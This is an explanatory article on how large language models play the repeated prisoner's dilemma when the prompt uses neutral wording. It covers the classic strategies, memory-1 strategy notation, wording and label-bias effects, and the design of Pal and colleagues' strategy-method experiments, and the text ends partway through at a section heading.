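# How large language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma under neutral wording

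## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and its best-known strategies

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the repeated version, the same two players play multiple rounds, so each can respond to the other's earlier choices. Economists, biologists and political scientists have used the game since the 1950s to study when self-interested parties cooperate.

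In the past few years, researchers have also tested how large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the game. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described the rules and points to five models without naming the game or mentioning cooperation, and asked for a move. They checked whether each model's answers formed a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, and whether they matched a known strategy such as tit-for-tat.

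### A single round

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story, in which a prosecutor questions two suspects separately and offers each a deal for confessing. The story is dispensable, since only the payoffs matter. Pal and colleagues label the cooperative action L and the defecting action R, and use these values (the row player's points come first):

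| | Other plays L | Other plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays L** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player plays R** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player chooses L, R earns 5 points and L earns 3. If the other player chooses R, R earns 1 and L earns 0. R earns more whatever the other player does, so it dominates L. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by choosing L. Mutual defection, where both choose R, is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

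In the repeated game, researchers usually also require that mutual cooperation earn more points than taking turns. The values 3, 0, 5, 1 meet this condition, because two players who alternate between L and R, always choosing opposite moves, average (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 points per round, which is less than the 3 they get when both choose L. If the 5 were a 7, alternating would average 3.5. Playing R every second round could then be the most cooperative thing a pair can do, and counting L's would no longer measure cooperation. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) also studies games in which alternating earns more than mutual cooperation.

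### Many rounds

Repetition changes the incentives because a defection now can cost the defector later. Direct reciprocity is the name for cooperation that rests on this mechanism: I cooperate with you today because your move tomorrow depends on mine. How strong the incentive is depends on how likely tomorrow is to come. Pal and colleagues express this as a stopping probability, w, the chance that the game ends after any given round. With w = 1 there is a single round. With w = 0.01 the game lasts 100 rounds on average, because the expected length is 1/w. A game with w = 0 never ends, and the average payoff per round then replaces the total. (Many texts use the continuation probability instead, which is 1 − w.)

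GRIM is a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. Against GRIM, a player who always cooperates earns 3 points a round, or 3/w in expectation, where w is the probability that the game ends after each round. A player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in every later round, or 4 + 1/w in expectation. Cooperation therefore does at least as well whenever w is 1/2 or less. Cooperating earns an expected 300 points against 104 for defecting at w = 0.01, but only 3.75 against 5.25 at w = 0.8.

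This argument holds only if the players do not know which round is last. If both know that round ten is the last, nothing can punish a defection in round ten, so both should defect there. But then round nine cannot influence round ten, so both should defect in round nine as well, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, people mostly do not play that way, and except in the last few rounds, they behave much the same in long games of known length as in games of uncertain length.

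### Many equilibria

A single round has only one Nash equilibrium, so it is clear whether a player chooses it, but the repeated game has a great many. A strategy played against a copy of itself is a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against itself. Always defecting (ALLD) meets this condition because, against an opponent who never cooperates, R earns 1 and L earns 0, so no reply does better than defecting. GRIM also meets it as long as w is at most 1/2, and two GRIM players cooperate in every round. Taking turns can also be an equilibrium if each player answers any departure from the pattern with permanent defection and the game is likely enough to continue.

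The folk theorem generalizes this point. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, for any fraction between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which mutual cooperation occurs in that fraction of rounds. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies how players learn because equilibrium analysis alone does not determine which of these outcomes occurs.

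A language model can therefore play a Nash equilibrium in more than one way. Pal and colleagues would expect a model whose play is consistent with equilibrium to show full cooperation with a copy of itself, full defection, alternation, or an "equalizer", a strategy that holds the opponent's payoff at one level whatever the opponent does. A model that always defects and a model that plays GRIM can both be playing equilibrium strategies. Always cooperating (ALLC) is not an equilibrium, because a defector earns 5 points a round against it, while ALLC earns only 3 against itself. How much a model cooperates is therefore a separate measurement from whether its strategy is an equilibrium, which also depends on the payoffs and on w. Two labels from *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) help to tell the equilibria apart. The paper sorts most of the classical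 strategies into partners, which achieve mutual cooperation, and rivals, which never let the other player come out ahead.

### Strategies as five numbers

A strategy for the repeated game is a complete plan, with a move for every possible history. After ten rounds there are already more than a million histories, so researchers usually restrict themselves to plans that look back a short way. A memory-1 strategy looks back one round. It consists of five probabilities of playing L:

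(p0; pLL, pLR, pRL, pRR)

p0 is the probability of cooperating in the first round. The other four are the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round, with the player's own move written first. So pLR is the probability of cooperating after being exploited (the player chose L and the other chose R), and pRL is the probability of cooperating after exploiting the other player. GRIM, written (1; 1, 0, 0, 0), opens with L, repeats L after mutual cooperation and plays R after any other outcome.

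Strategies that depend only on the last interaction are a restricted set, but they describe most human play well in a series of economic experiments cited by Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*.

Many papers omit p0 and give only the other four numbers, because they assume that players occasionally make mistakes, which in a long game eventually erase the effect of the opening. Pal and colleagues assume no mistakes, so the opening can affect every later round. In their example, two players copy each other's last move. One opens with L with probability 0.4 and the other with probability 0.6. They end up in permanent cooperation with probability 0.24, in permanent defection with probability 0.24, and in endless alternation with probability 0.52. With the payoffs above, they average 2.26 points per round, compared with 3 for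 two players certain to cooperate.

### Where the named strategies come from

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the game. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 63, and tit-for-tat (TFT), submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton brought TFT into evolutionary theory in a 1981 paper. The payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1 also come from Axelrod's tournaments.

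TFT's reputation has since declined somewhat. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. TFT came first in about 63% of the runs and an entry by Otto Borufsen in about 31%, so different random numbers could have produced a different winner. They also found that the original set of entries was especially favourable to TFT. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that does well against every kind of field. A model that plays TFT therefore does not necessarily play well.

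TFT also has a specific weakness, which is that it handles mistakes badly. If one of two TFT players defects by accident, the other copies the defection, the first copies that, and they take turns exploiting each other until another accident intervenes. Over a long game with occasional errors they average 2.25 points, no better than two players who toss coins. Per Molander showed in 1985 that a player can repair this by sometimes cooperating after a defection. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund took up the idea in 1992 as generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), which forgives with a small probability q. Molander's formula for the most generous safe value gives q = 1/3 at the payoffs used here. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints 25%, but the formula it quotes yields one third.)

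A year later Nowak and Sigmund reported the success of a different strategy in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1. In their simulations, strategies competed and mutated over ten million generations. Steady cooperation emerged by the end of 90% of the runs, and strategies close to WSLS dominated more than 90% of those.

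GRIM goes back at least to a 1971 paper by the economist James Friedman. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) introduced Forgiver, the most recently named of these strategies. Forgiver defects once after the other player defects, then returns to cooperation even if the other has defected again. Marcus Frean had found a related probabilistic strategy, known as "Firm but Fair", in 1994.

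| Strategy | (p0; pLL, pLR, pRL, pRR) | Rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | (1; 1, 1, 1, 1) | Always cooperate | – |
| ALLD | (0; 0, 0, 0, 0) | Always defect | – |
| TFT | (1; 1, 0, 1, 0) | Copy the other's last move | Rapoport's tournament entry; Axelrod and Hamilton 1981 |
| GTFT | (1; 1, q, 1, q) | As TFT, but forgive a defection with probability q | Molander 1985; Nowak and Sigmund 1992 |
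| WSLS | (1; 1, 0, 0, 1) | Cooperate if both made the same move, otherwise defect | Nowak and Sigmund 1993 |
| GRIM | (1; 1, 0, 0, 0) | Cooperate only while both have cooperated | Friedman 1971 |
| Forgiver | (1; 1, 0, 1, 1) | Defect only in the round after being exploited | Frean 1994; Zagorsky and colleagues |

ALLC, ALLD, TFT and GTFT are reactive strategies, which depend only on the other player's last move. For these strategies, pLL equals pRL and pLR equals pRR, so two probabilities describe each strategy after the first round. Wolfe and Plotkin call them reciprocity (the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperates) and forgiveness (the chance of cooperating after the other player defects). WSLS, GRIM and Forgiver also use the player's own last move.

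That extra information can help a pair recover from a mistake. Suppose one of two WSLS players defects by accident. Both defect in the next round, and because their moves now match, both then return to cooperation. Two GRIM players never cooperate again after such a mistake.

Forgiver's success when players move in turn does not automatically carry over to the simultaneous game that Pal and colleagues put to language models. In the alternating game that Zagorsky and colleagues studied, a pair of Forgivers recovers from an accident within three rounds. In the simultaneous game, it follows from the five numbers that the exploited player defects once while the other goes back to cooperating. Then the roles reverse, and the two keep trading places just as TFT players do.

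Six rounds against ALLD show how differently two cooperative strategies can treat a persistent defector:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Points | ALLD's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | L | R | R | R | R | R | 5 | 10 |
| Forgiver | L | R | L | R | L | R | 3 | 18 |

TFT loses once and then defends itself. Forgiver offers cooperation again every second round, and ALLD takes 5 points each time.

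In this game, GRIM would have made exactly the same moves as TFT, and WSLS the same moves as Forgiver. The strategies in each pair differ only in pRL, the response to having exploited a cooperator, and that situation never arises against ALLD. Someone who watched only these games could not tell the two strategies in a pair apart, however many rounds were played.

### Chat models, prompts and baselines

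A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. A chat model is one that its developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The text it receives, called the prompt, often consists of a system prompt with standing instructions and a user prompt with the request. Pal and colleagues kept the system prompt to three words, "Follow specified goals", and put the game in the user prompt.

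The software draws each answer from the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If a model gives L a probability of 70% and R 30% at temperature 1, those probabilities become about 84% and 16% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software takes the likelier option, L. Pal and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for four of their models. For the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5, they fixed the random seed and asked for a high level of reasoning effort. These settings make answers more repeatable, though not perfectly so.

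People who use chat models usually assign them a role, describe a business situation or state a goal, and any of these might change how the model plays. Measuring such a change requires a baseline in which the model plays the same game, with the same payoffs, without the addition. Even one extra fact can matter. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, would not cooperate again once its opponent had defected. When they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it went back to cooperating.

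## Writing a prompt that does not suggest cooperation

Language models are trained on textbooks and articles that often present the prisoner's dilemma along with advice to start by cooperating. If a prompt names the game, a model may repeat that advice without taking the payoffs into account. Pal and colleagues therefore leave the name, the story and the usual vocabulary out of their prompt.

### The prompt line by line

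Pal and colleagues use the same text for every question except the closing lines, which tell the model either that this is the first round or what happened in the previous one.

| Part of the prompt | What it leaves out | What it may still suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The model is in an interaction with another agent | "Game", "opponent", "partner" | That the other side is also an AI program |
| The interaction has several rounds | A known last round | A fairly short game |
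| Each side chooses L or R without knowing the other's choice | "Cooperate" and "defect" | Left and right, with L always first |
| Four sentences give the points for each pair of choices | Prison terms, money, moral language | The textbook game, because 3, 0, 5 and 1 are its best-known payoffs |
| The final reward is the total number of points over all rounds | Any comparison with the other agent's total | That more points are better |
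| After round one, both agents' last choices and points | Any judgment of those choices, such as "betrayed" | That the last round should affect the next choice |
| The model must answer with one character and no explanation | A written argument | A quick answer |

The line about several rounds doesn't give the stopping probability, w. Pal and colleagues later test the answers for equilibrium at w = 0 and w = 0.01, neither of which appears in the prompt. At w = 0.01 the game lasts 100 rounds on average, which few people would call "several". If a model answers as though the game lasts five or six rounds, the future counts for much less than the analysis assumes.

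The prompt also leaves the goal open. The system prompt is "Follow specified goals", but the user prompt only defines a reward, without an instruction to maximize it. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o never opened with L, although each had done so in at least 41 of 50 trials without it. The neutral prompt therefore measures what a model does without an explicit goal. If the model cooperates, its answer alone does not show whether it expects cooperation to earn more points or is pursuing something other than points.

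The one-character answer makes the results easy to count and keeps the wording of an explanation from influencing the choice. But it leaves Pal and colleagues with no record of why a model chose L or how it interpreted the game.

### What happens when the words change

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested whether models respond to the payoffs or to the vocabulary by asking GPT-4o and the open model Mistral-Nemo for their first move under three wordings. One named the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Another dropped the name but kept the prisoners, the prison sentences and the words "cooperate" and "defect". The neutral wording described a "competition" in which players choose X or Y and lose dollars.

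For each wording, Ong also ran a flipped version in which the two actions exchanged payoffs. In the named game, mutual "defection" now gave each prisoner one year in prison and mutual "cooperation" gave three. A model that usually cooperates should change its answer after the flip if it goes by the payoffs rather than the words.

The table gives the share of runs in which the model chose "defect" or Y, before and after the flip, with 20 runs per condition:

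| Wording | GPT-4o, with reasoning | GPT-4o, without | Mistral-Nemo, with reasoning | Mistral-Nemo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Unnamed, same vocabulary | 0.00 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.70 | 0.10 → 0.15 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Neutral (X and Y) | 0.05 → 1.00 | 0.25 → 0.70 | 0.11 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.90 |

In the named game, neither model ever changed its answer, which under the payoffs meant that both were now defecting every time. Written reasoning did not help, because both models reasoned that tit-for-tat is a good strategy and that it opens by cooperating.

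The neutral row is easy to misread because Ong calls all these figures defect rates, even though Y is the cooperative action after the flip. GPT-4o with reasoning cooperated in 95% of runs before the flip and 100% after it. Without reasoning, it cooperated in 75% before and 70% after. In this experiment, neutral wording made cooperation follow the payoffs instead of the word, but did not remove it.

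Ong changed several things between the last two wordings, including the labels, the prison story and the unit of payment. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) changed the wording in smaller steps. They used four open models: Meta's Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion. Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself and answered with a single word.

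They began with a prompt that named the game and mentioned that both players defect in equilibrium. They then removed that hint, replaced the game's name with a neutral task description, rescaled the payoffs from 3, 0, 5, 1 to 7, 1, 11, 3, and finally replaced Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square. The table shows how often one of the two copies cooperated at temperature 0.7, as a mean and standard deviation over runs. The figure in parentheses comes from a single run at temperature 0.

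| Condition | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hint removed | 0.03 ± 0.01 (0.02) | 1.00 ± 0.00 (1.00) | 1.00 ± 0.00 (1.00) | 0.91 ± 0.13 (1.00) |
| Name removed | 0.51 ± 0.39 (1.00) | 1.00 ± 0.00 (1.00) | 1.00 ± 0.00 (1.00) | 1.00 ± 0.00 (1.00) |
| Payoffs rescaled | 1.00 ± 0.00 (1.00) | 1.00 ± 0.00 (1.00) | 1.00 ± 0.00 (1.00) | 0.89 ± 0.16 (1.00) |
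| Circle and Square | 0.72 ± 0.32 (1.00) | 0.52 ± 0.13 (0.74) | 0.36 ± 0.29 (0.08) | 0.47 ± 0.21 (1.00) |

The three larger models cooperated in nearly every round when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect. With Circle and Square, their cooperation rates fell to between 36% and 52%. The smallest model almost always defected in the named game, but at temperature 0 it cooperated in every round once the name was removed, so the name can discourage cooperation as well as encourage it.

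### Evidence from inside the 8B model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked for the effect of the labels inside Llama 8B. They used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the model's state after each layer of processing into the answer it would give if processing stopped there. With the words Cooperate and Defect, Defect was more likely in the early and middle layers. The probability of Cooperate then rose to 95% near the end, before dropping to 39% at the final layer. The pattern was much the same in all four conditions that used those words. With Circle and Square, the probability of the cooperative shape peaked early, at 99%, and fell to 15% by the final layer, with no late rise.

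Fixing one component of the model's internal state at different values moved the probability of cooperation from 0% to 92.5%.

This is good evidence that the 8B model processes the two sets of labels differently, but it explains less about behavior. The late rise looks the same in the named game, where the model cooperates in 2% of rounds, and in the unnamed game, where it cooperates in all of them at temperature 0. The internal tests also used a different prompt format from the played games. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the extraction on fresh prompts, they found a different component, which gave much weaker control over the choice. They did not run the control experiments on the larger models, the ones whose cooperation depends on the words.

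### The 48 random games

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 games with random payoffs and actions labeled Circle and Square. Six were social dilemmas, in which each player has a dominant action but both would do better if neither used it. The three larger models, which had cooperated in every round of the named game, cooperated in 0% to 39% of rounds in these six. Qwen 72B never cooperated in more than 1% of rounds. Llama 8B cooperated in 95% of rounds in one dilemma, in 31% in another and almost never in the other four.

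These games differ from the standard one in their payoffs as well as their labels. The payoffs are asymmetric, and in four of the six dilemmas at least one player earns only one point more per round from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. In the standard game, both players earn two points more, which triples their earnings. In four of the dilemmas, the players must also choose different shapes to reach the cooperative outcome. The two Llama models cooperated most in the other two, where the players must choose the same shape. Low cooperation in these games may therefore reflect weak or confusing incentives as well as neutral labels.

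The random games also revealed no hidden ability to find equilibria. Qwen 72B came close to one in 42% of the 48 games, and Llama 70B in none. However, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measure distance from the equilibria of a single round, so full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma counts as the largest possible failure, even though the repeated game has cooperative equilibria.

### Why neutral labels gave different results

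The two experiments seem to conflict. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that neutral labels disrupted cooperation, but all five models that Pal and colleagues tested mostly opened with L, the cooperative move, and chose it in every trial after a round of mutual cooperation. An earlier result also fits with stable cooperation. According to Pal and colleagues' review, GPT-4 kept playing the same way when Akata and colleagues renamed the actions and replaced points with dollars or coins.

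The results may conflict partly because the teams measured different things. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report the share of cooperative moves over a whole game, while Pal and colleagues ask separate questions about single situations. A player can always cooperate after mutual cooperation and still have a low cooperation rate over a long game. Suppose two GRIM players each choose R by accident 5% of the time while cooperating. The first accident permanently ends cooperation, so over 50 rounds each player cooperates only about 19% of the time.

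Temperature makes such accidents more or less likely, and is the only explanation with some direct evidence. Pal and colleagues set it to 0 where they could, while Lekeas and Stamatopoulos mainly used 0.7. In the temperature-0 runs with Circle and Square, Llama 8B and Qwen 72B cooperated in every round and Llama 70B in 74% of rounds, which removes much of the conflict for those three models. Qwen 32B's cooperation instead fell from 36% to 8%. Each model had only one temperature-0 run with these labels, and Pal and colleagues did not repeat their experiment at a higher temperature.

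Model size is a poor explanation for the difference between the two teams' results. Llama 3.3 70B, which opened with L in all 50 of Pal and colleagues' trials, has as many parameters as the Llama 70B model whose cooperation fell to 52%. Llama 3.3 is a later release, so differences in training could still matter, but this is untested because neither team ran the other's models.

The prompts differ in several ways whose effects nobody has separated. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos showed the payoffs as a matrix, while Pal and colleagues wrote them out in sentences. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also told the model that it was a rational agent whose goal was to maximize its own cumulative payoff. That instruction cannot explain the drop in cooperation by itself, because the larger models cooperated under the same instruction when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect. It could still make cooperation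 more fragile. When Pal and colleagues added their own sentence about maximizing points, Llama 3.3 70B still opened with L every time, but its strategy changed to GRIM.

Researchers have only partly tested the effect of history length. Pal and colleagues' main questions mention only the previous round, while Lekeas and Stamatopoulos listed every earlier round, up to 49 of them. Pal and colleagues also ran ten-round games with the full history in the prompt, and cooperation under L and R persisted, so a record of nine rounds is not enough to end it, at least at their settings. Nobody has tried the L and R prompt with a much longer record.

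The most likely explanation is that random choices at temperature 0.7 produce occasional defections, and that models instructed to maximize their own payoff do not return to cooperation afterward. Running both prompts on the same models at both temperatures would test this.

### Is it cooperation or a preference for L?

In Pal and colleagues' prompt, L is always the cooperative action. The prompt always lists L before the other option, and it gives the payoff for both players choosing L first. A model that simply prefers the letter L, or the first option, would look cooperative.

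Satla and Nagaraj (2026) show in *Labels, Sources and Routes* how common such preferences are. They gave 59 model versions choices where any option was acceptable, so an unbiased model would spread its answers evenly. The answers were uneven in 743 of 1,053 tests. With arbitrary identifiers as labels, the kind closest to L and R, they were uneven in 199 of 363 tests. The first option drew more choices than expected in 265 of 711 comparisons.

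For most of their models, Pal and colleagues' one-shot game rules out the simplest version of this worry, that the model picks L regardless of the situation. In that game, which uses the same letters in the same order, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never chose L in 50 trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 8 times. Llama 3.3 70B chose L all 50 times, so its opening move could be a preference for the letter or the position. After being exploited in the repeated game, however, it chose L in only 13 of 50 trials.

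The one-shot game cannot rule out a weaker bias toward L, because R is so clearly better there that a model with a slight preference for L might still choose R. In the repeated game, both moves are defensible, so at temperature 0 a slight preference can decide every answer. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues set the payoffs so that mutual L earned exactly as much as mutual R, which left nothing to gain from cooperating. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still opened with L in all 50 trials. Either a habit of opening cooperatively or a bias toward L would explain this.

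The remedy is to swap the letters and the order separately, because swapping only one can leave a bias toward the other in place. In the repeated games in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models put too much probability on the action labeled A, and the bias stayed with the letter when the researchers reversed the order. In other models or prompts, it might stay with the position.

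*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) uses a design worth copying in its tests of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Each letter stands for each action equally often and appears equally often in each position, so the researchers can measure bias toward a letter and bias toward a position. Doing the same with L and R would take four versions of the prompt. Pal and colleagues' baseline needed 1,250 answers from the five models (50 trials for each of five situations), so the three extra versions would need 3,750 more, compared with about 40,000 in their whole study.

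Another approach is to randomize. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) drew one of six letter pairs for each trial and shuffled the order of the options in every round. This keeps a fixed bias toward a letter or position from favoring cooperation on average, but measuring that bias requires breaking the results down by letter and position.

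Other papers vary in how they label the options. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always uses A and B in the same order and lists this as an unresolved question in its limitations section. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Option A is defection and Option B is cooperation, so a bias toward the first letter would lower measured cooperation there but raise it in Pal and colleagues' experiment.

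Ong's flip partly serves as a label swap. Both models mostly switched from X to Y when Y became the cooperative action, so a fixed preference for X cannot explain their answers. But Ong also reordered the payoff sentences, and the better mutual outcome came first in both versions. A model that picks whichever letter appears in the first payoff sentence would have switched in the same way.

### Recognizing the game without its name

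A model may recognize the prisoner's dilemma even if the prompt does not name it. GPT-4o did so in Ong's experiment when the prompt still mentioned prisoners. Under the neutral wording, with the payoffs flipped, GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that it would "test cooperation" by choosing Y, which was the cooperative action, although the prompt did not contain the word "cooperation".

The payoffs in Pal and colleagues' prompt (3, 0, 5 and 1) gave the models another clue that the game was the prisoner's dilemma. Nobody knows how many of the five models recognized it, because the prompt forbids explanations. The simplest check is to show each model the same prompt in a separate conversation and ask whether it describes a known game. This would show whether a model can recognize the game, but not whether recognition caused its choice.

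Ong's flip does not test for recognition either. It separates the payoffs from the vocabulary, but under neutral labels the flipped game is still a prisoner's dilemma with the letters exchanged, so a model that recognizes the structure would pass. A better test would change the payoffs just enough to make a different game while keeping the text almost identical. A model should then change its play if it uses the payoffs, but not if it relies on a superficial resemblance to the prisoner's dilemma.

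The results would generalize less if the model recognized the prisoner's dilemma despite the neutral wording. A model that has learned cooperation as the standard advice for this game may not cooperate in a less familiar one with similar incentives. The results would still be meaningful, since a model may also recognize the dilemma in a real business decision.

### How large wording effects can be

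People also respond to the name of a game. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under one of two names, with identical rules and payoffs. About two thirds cooperated in the first round when it was called the "Community Game", compared with about one third when it was called the "Wall Street Game". Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) report in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* that Engel and colleagues (2025) found framing can also strongly affect machines playing the prisoner's dilemma, in ways that resemble its effects on people.

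Models also react to differences that people would probably overlook. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. Both players received the same persona, a strategic participant who wants to maximize long-term payoff. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the persona was written as ordinary sentences, and in 23.0% when it was written as a bulleted list.

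They also varied the description of the game and the layout of the history. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each change produced. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2* | 77.7* | 36.0* | 7.7* |
| Description of the game | 19.3* | 3.3* | 9.0 | 8.8* |
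| Layout of the history | 6.2* | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The persona result reflects differences in wording as well as formatting. The sentences describe a participant "focused on maximizing" payoff, while the list commands the participant to maximize it. Interaction between the two players also enlarged the effect. Against four fixed programs, the same change moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 points on average.

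Pal and colleagues' neutral prompt has no persona, and their main questions do not involve a live opponent, so the largest figures in the table do not apply directly. The rows for the game description and the history are closer to their case. Judging by those rows, rewording a neutral prompt could shift cooperation by between almost nothing and about 20 points, depending on the model. This is only a rough guide, because none of Ye and colleagues' game descriptions used neutral labels.

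Montero-Porras and colleagues also found that changing a single sentence can affect a model's choices. They showed seven models a pre-filled choice in two one-shot group dilemmas and varied the sentence that introduced it. The same model could follow the pre-filled choice closely under one phrasing and almost ignore it under another.

In an earlier position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye and colleagues argue that researchers should claim no more than their robustness checks support. If the claim is that cooperation is a stable equilibrium, they recommend checking the persona format and the description of the game before the layout of the history. Pal and colleagues varied the payoffs, the stopping probability and the added instructions, but they kept one basic neutral wording, so it is unknown how much their results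 would change if that wording were paraphrased.

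## Asking a model for its strategy

A strategy is a plan for every possible history, but a model gives only one move at a time. Researchers can let the model play and infer the plan from its moves, or they can describe each possible history and ask for the next move. Experimental economists, who face the same choice with human players, call the first the direct-response method and the second the strategy method. According to *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025), the main weakness of the direct-response method is that it often leaves part of the strategy unobserved.

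### What a played game leaves out

Suppose two players choose L in all ten rounds of a game. Each player opens with L and then answers mutual cooperation with L nine times. Nobody defects, so the game provides no evidence about pLR, pRL or pRR. ALLC, TFT, GTFT, WSLS, GRIM and Forgiver would all produce the same ten moves, although they respond differently to a defection. More rounds of mutual cooperation would not distinguish them. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, met this problem when they matched ten-round games to named strategies, so they recorded every strategy that fit a game exactly instead of picking one.

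The same thing happened when Pal and colleagues paired their five models in every combination and told them the game would last at least ten rounds. All 300 moves in the fifteen games were L. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 played identically in these games, but when asked what they would do after mutual defection, GPT-4o always chose R and Claude Sonnet 4 always chose L.

An observer can learn more about a model's strategy when its opponent is less cooperative. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three older models play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random, with a probability that was fixed within each game and varied from 0 to 1 between games. Most such opponents expose a model to both cooperation and defection. But an observer can learn pRL and pRR only if the model itself has chosen R, so no opponent can reveal them for a model that always cooperates.

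### Five questions, fifty times each

Pal and colleagues ask each model directly what it would do in every situation. They send the neutral prompt with one of five endings: this is the first round, or the previous round was LL, LR, RL or RR. They send each version 50 times in separate calls with no record of the others, so estimating a complete memory-1 strategy takes 250 calls. The share of L's among the 50 answers is their estimate of the probability that the model chooses L in that situation. For example, Llama 3.3 70B chose L in 13 of 50 calls after being exploited (LR), so its estimated pLR is 0.26.

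They also asked about the previous two rounds, which takes 21 situations: one for the opening, four for round two (one for each outcome of round one) and sixteen for later rounds (four outcomes of the last round times four of the round before). Going back three rounds would take 85 situations, or 4,250 calls per model. The supplement's template for the later-round questions gives both agents the same number of points for the last round. This is probably a misprint, but if the prompts contained it too, they showed equal scores for an exploited player and its exploiter.

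The designs that Pal and colleagues describe account for 37,350 of their roughly 40,000 calls:

| Experiment | Situations | Versions of the prompt | Calls for all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, alone and with nine framing sentences | 5 | 10 | 12,500 |
| Stopping probability | 5 | 4 | 5,000 |
| Payoffs | 5 | 11 | 13,750 |
| Two-round histories | 21 | 1 | 5,250 |
| One-shot game | 1 | 1 | 250 |
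| Played games of ten rounds | – | 2 | 600 |

The full settings for each model were:

| Model | Settings |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Temperature 0, top-p 10⁻⁸ |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Temperature 0, seed 42 |
| GPT-4o | Temperature 0, seed 42 |
| GPT-5 | High reasoning effort, seed 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Temperature 0, top-p 10⁻⁸ |

Top-p restricts the draw to the most likely answers whose probabilities add up to p, so a value this small leaves only one. The seed is the number the software uses to generate its random draws, and the same seed should produce the same draws. The table lists no temperature for GPT-5 because, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), users cannot set it.

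Any such experiment also needs a rule for replies that are not valid moves. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) discarded invalid replies and repeated the prompt until the model gave a valid one. Han and colleagues tried up to three times and recorded a defection if every try failed, which can only lower measured cooperation.

### How much fifty answers can establish

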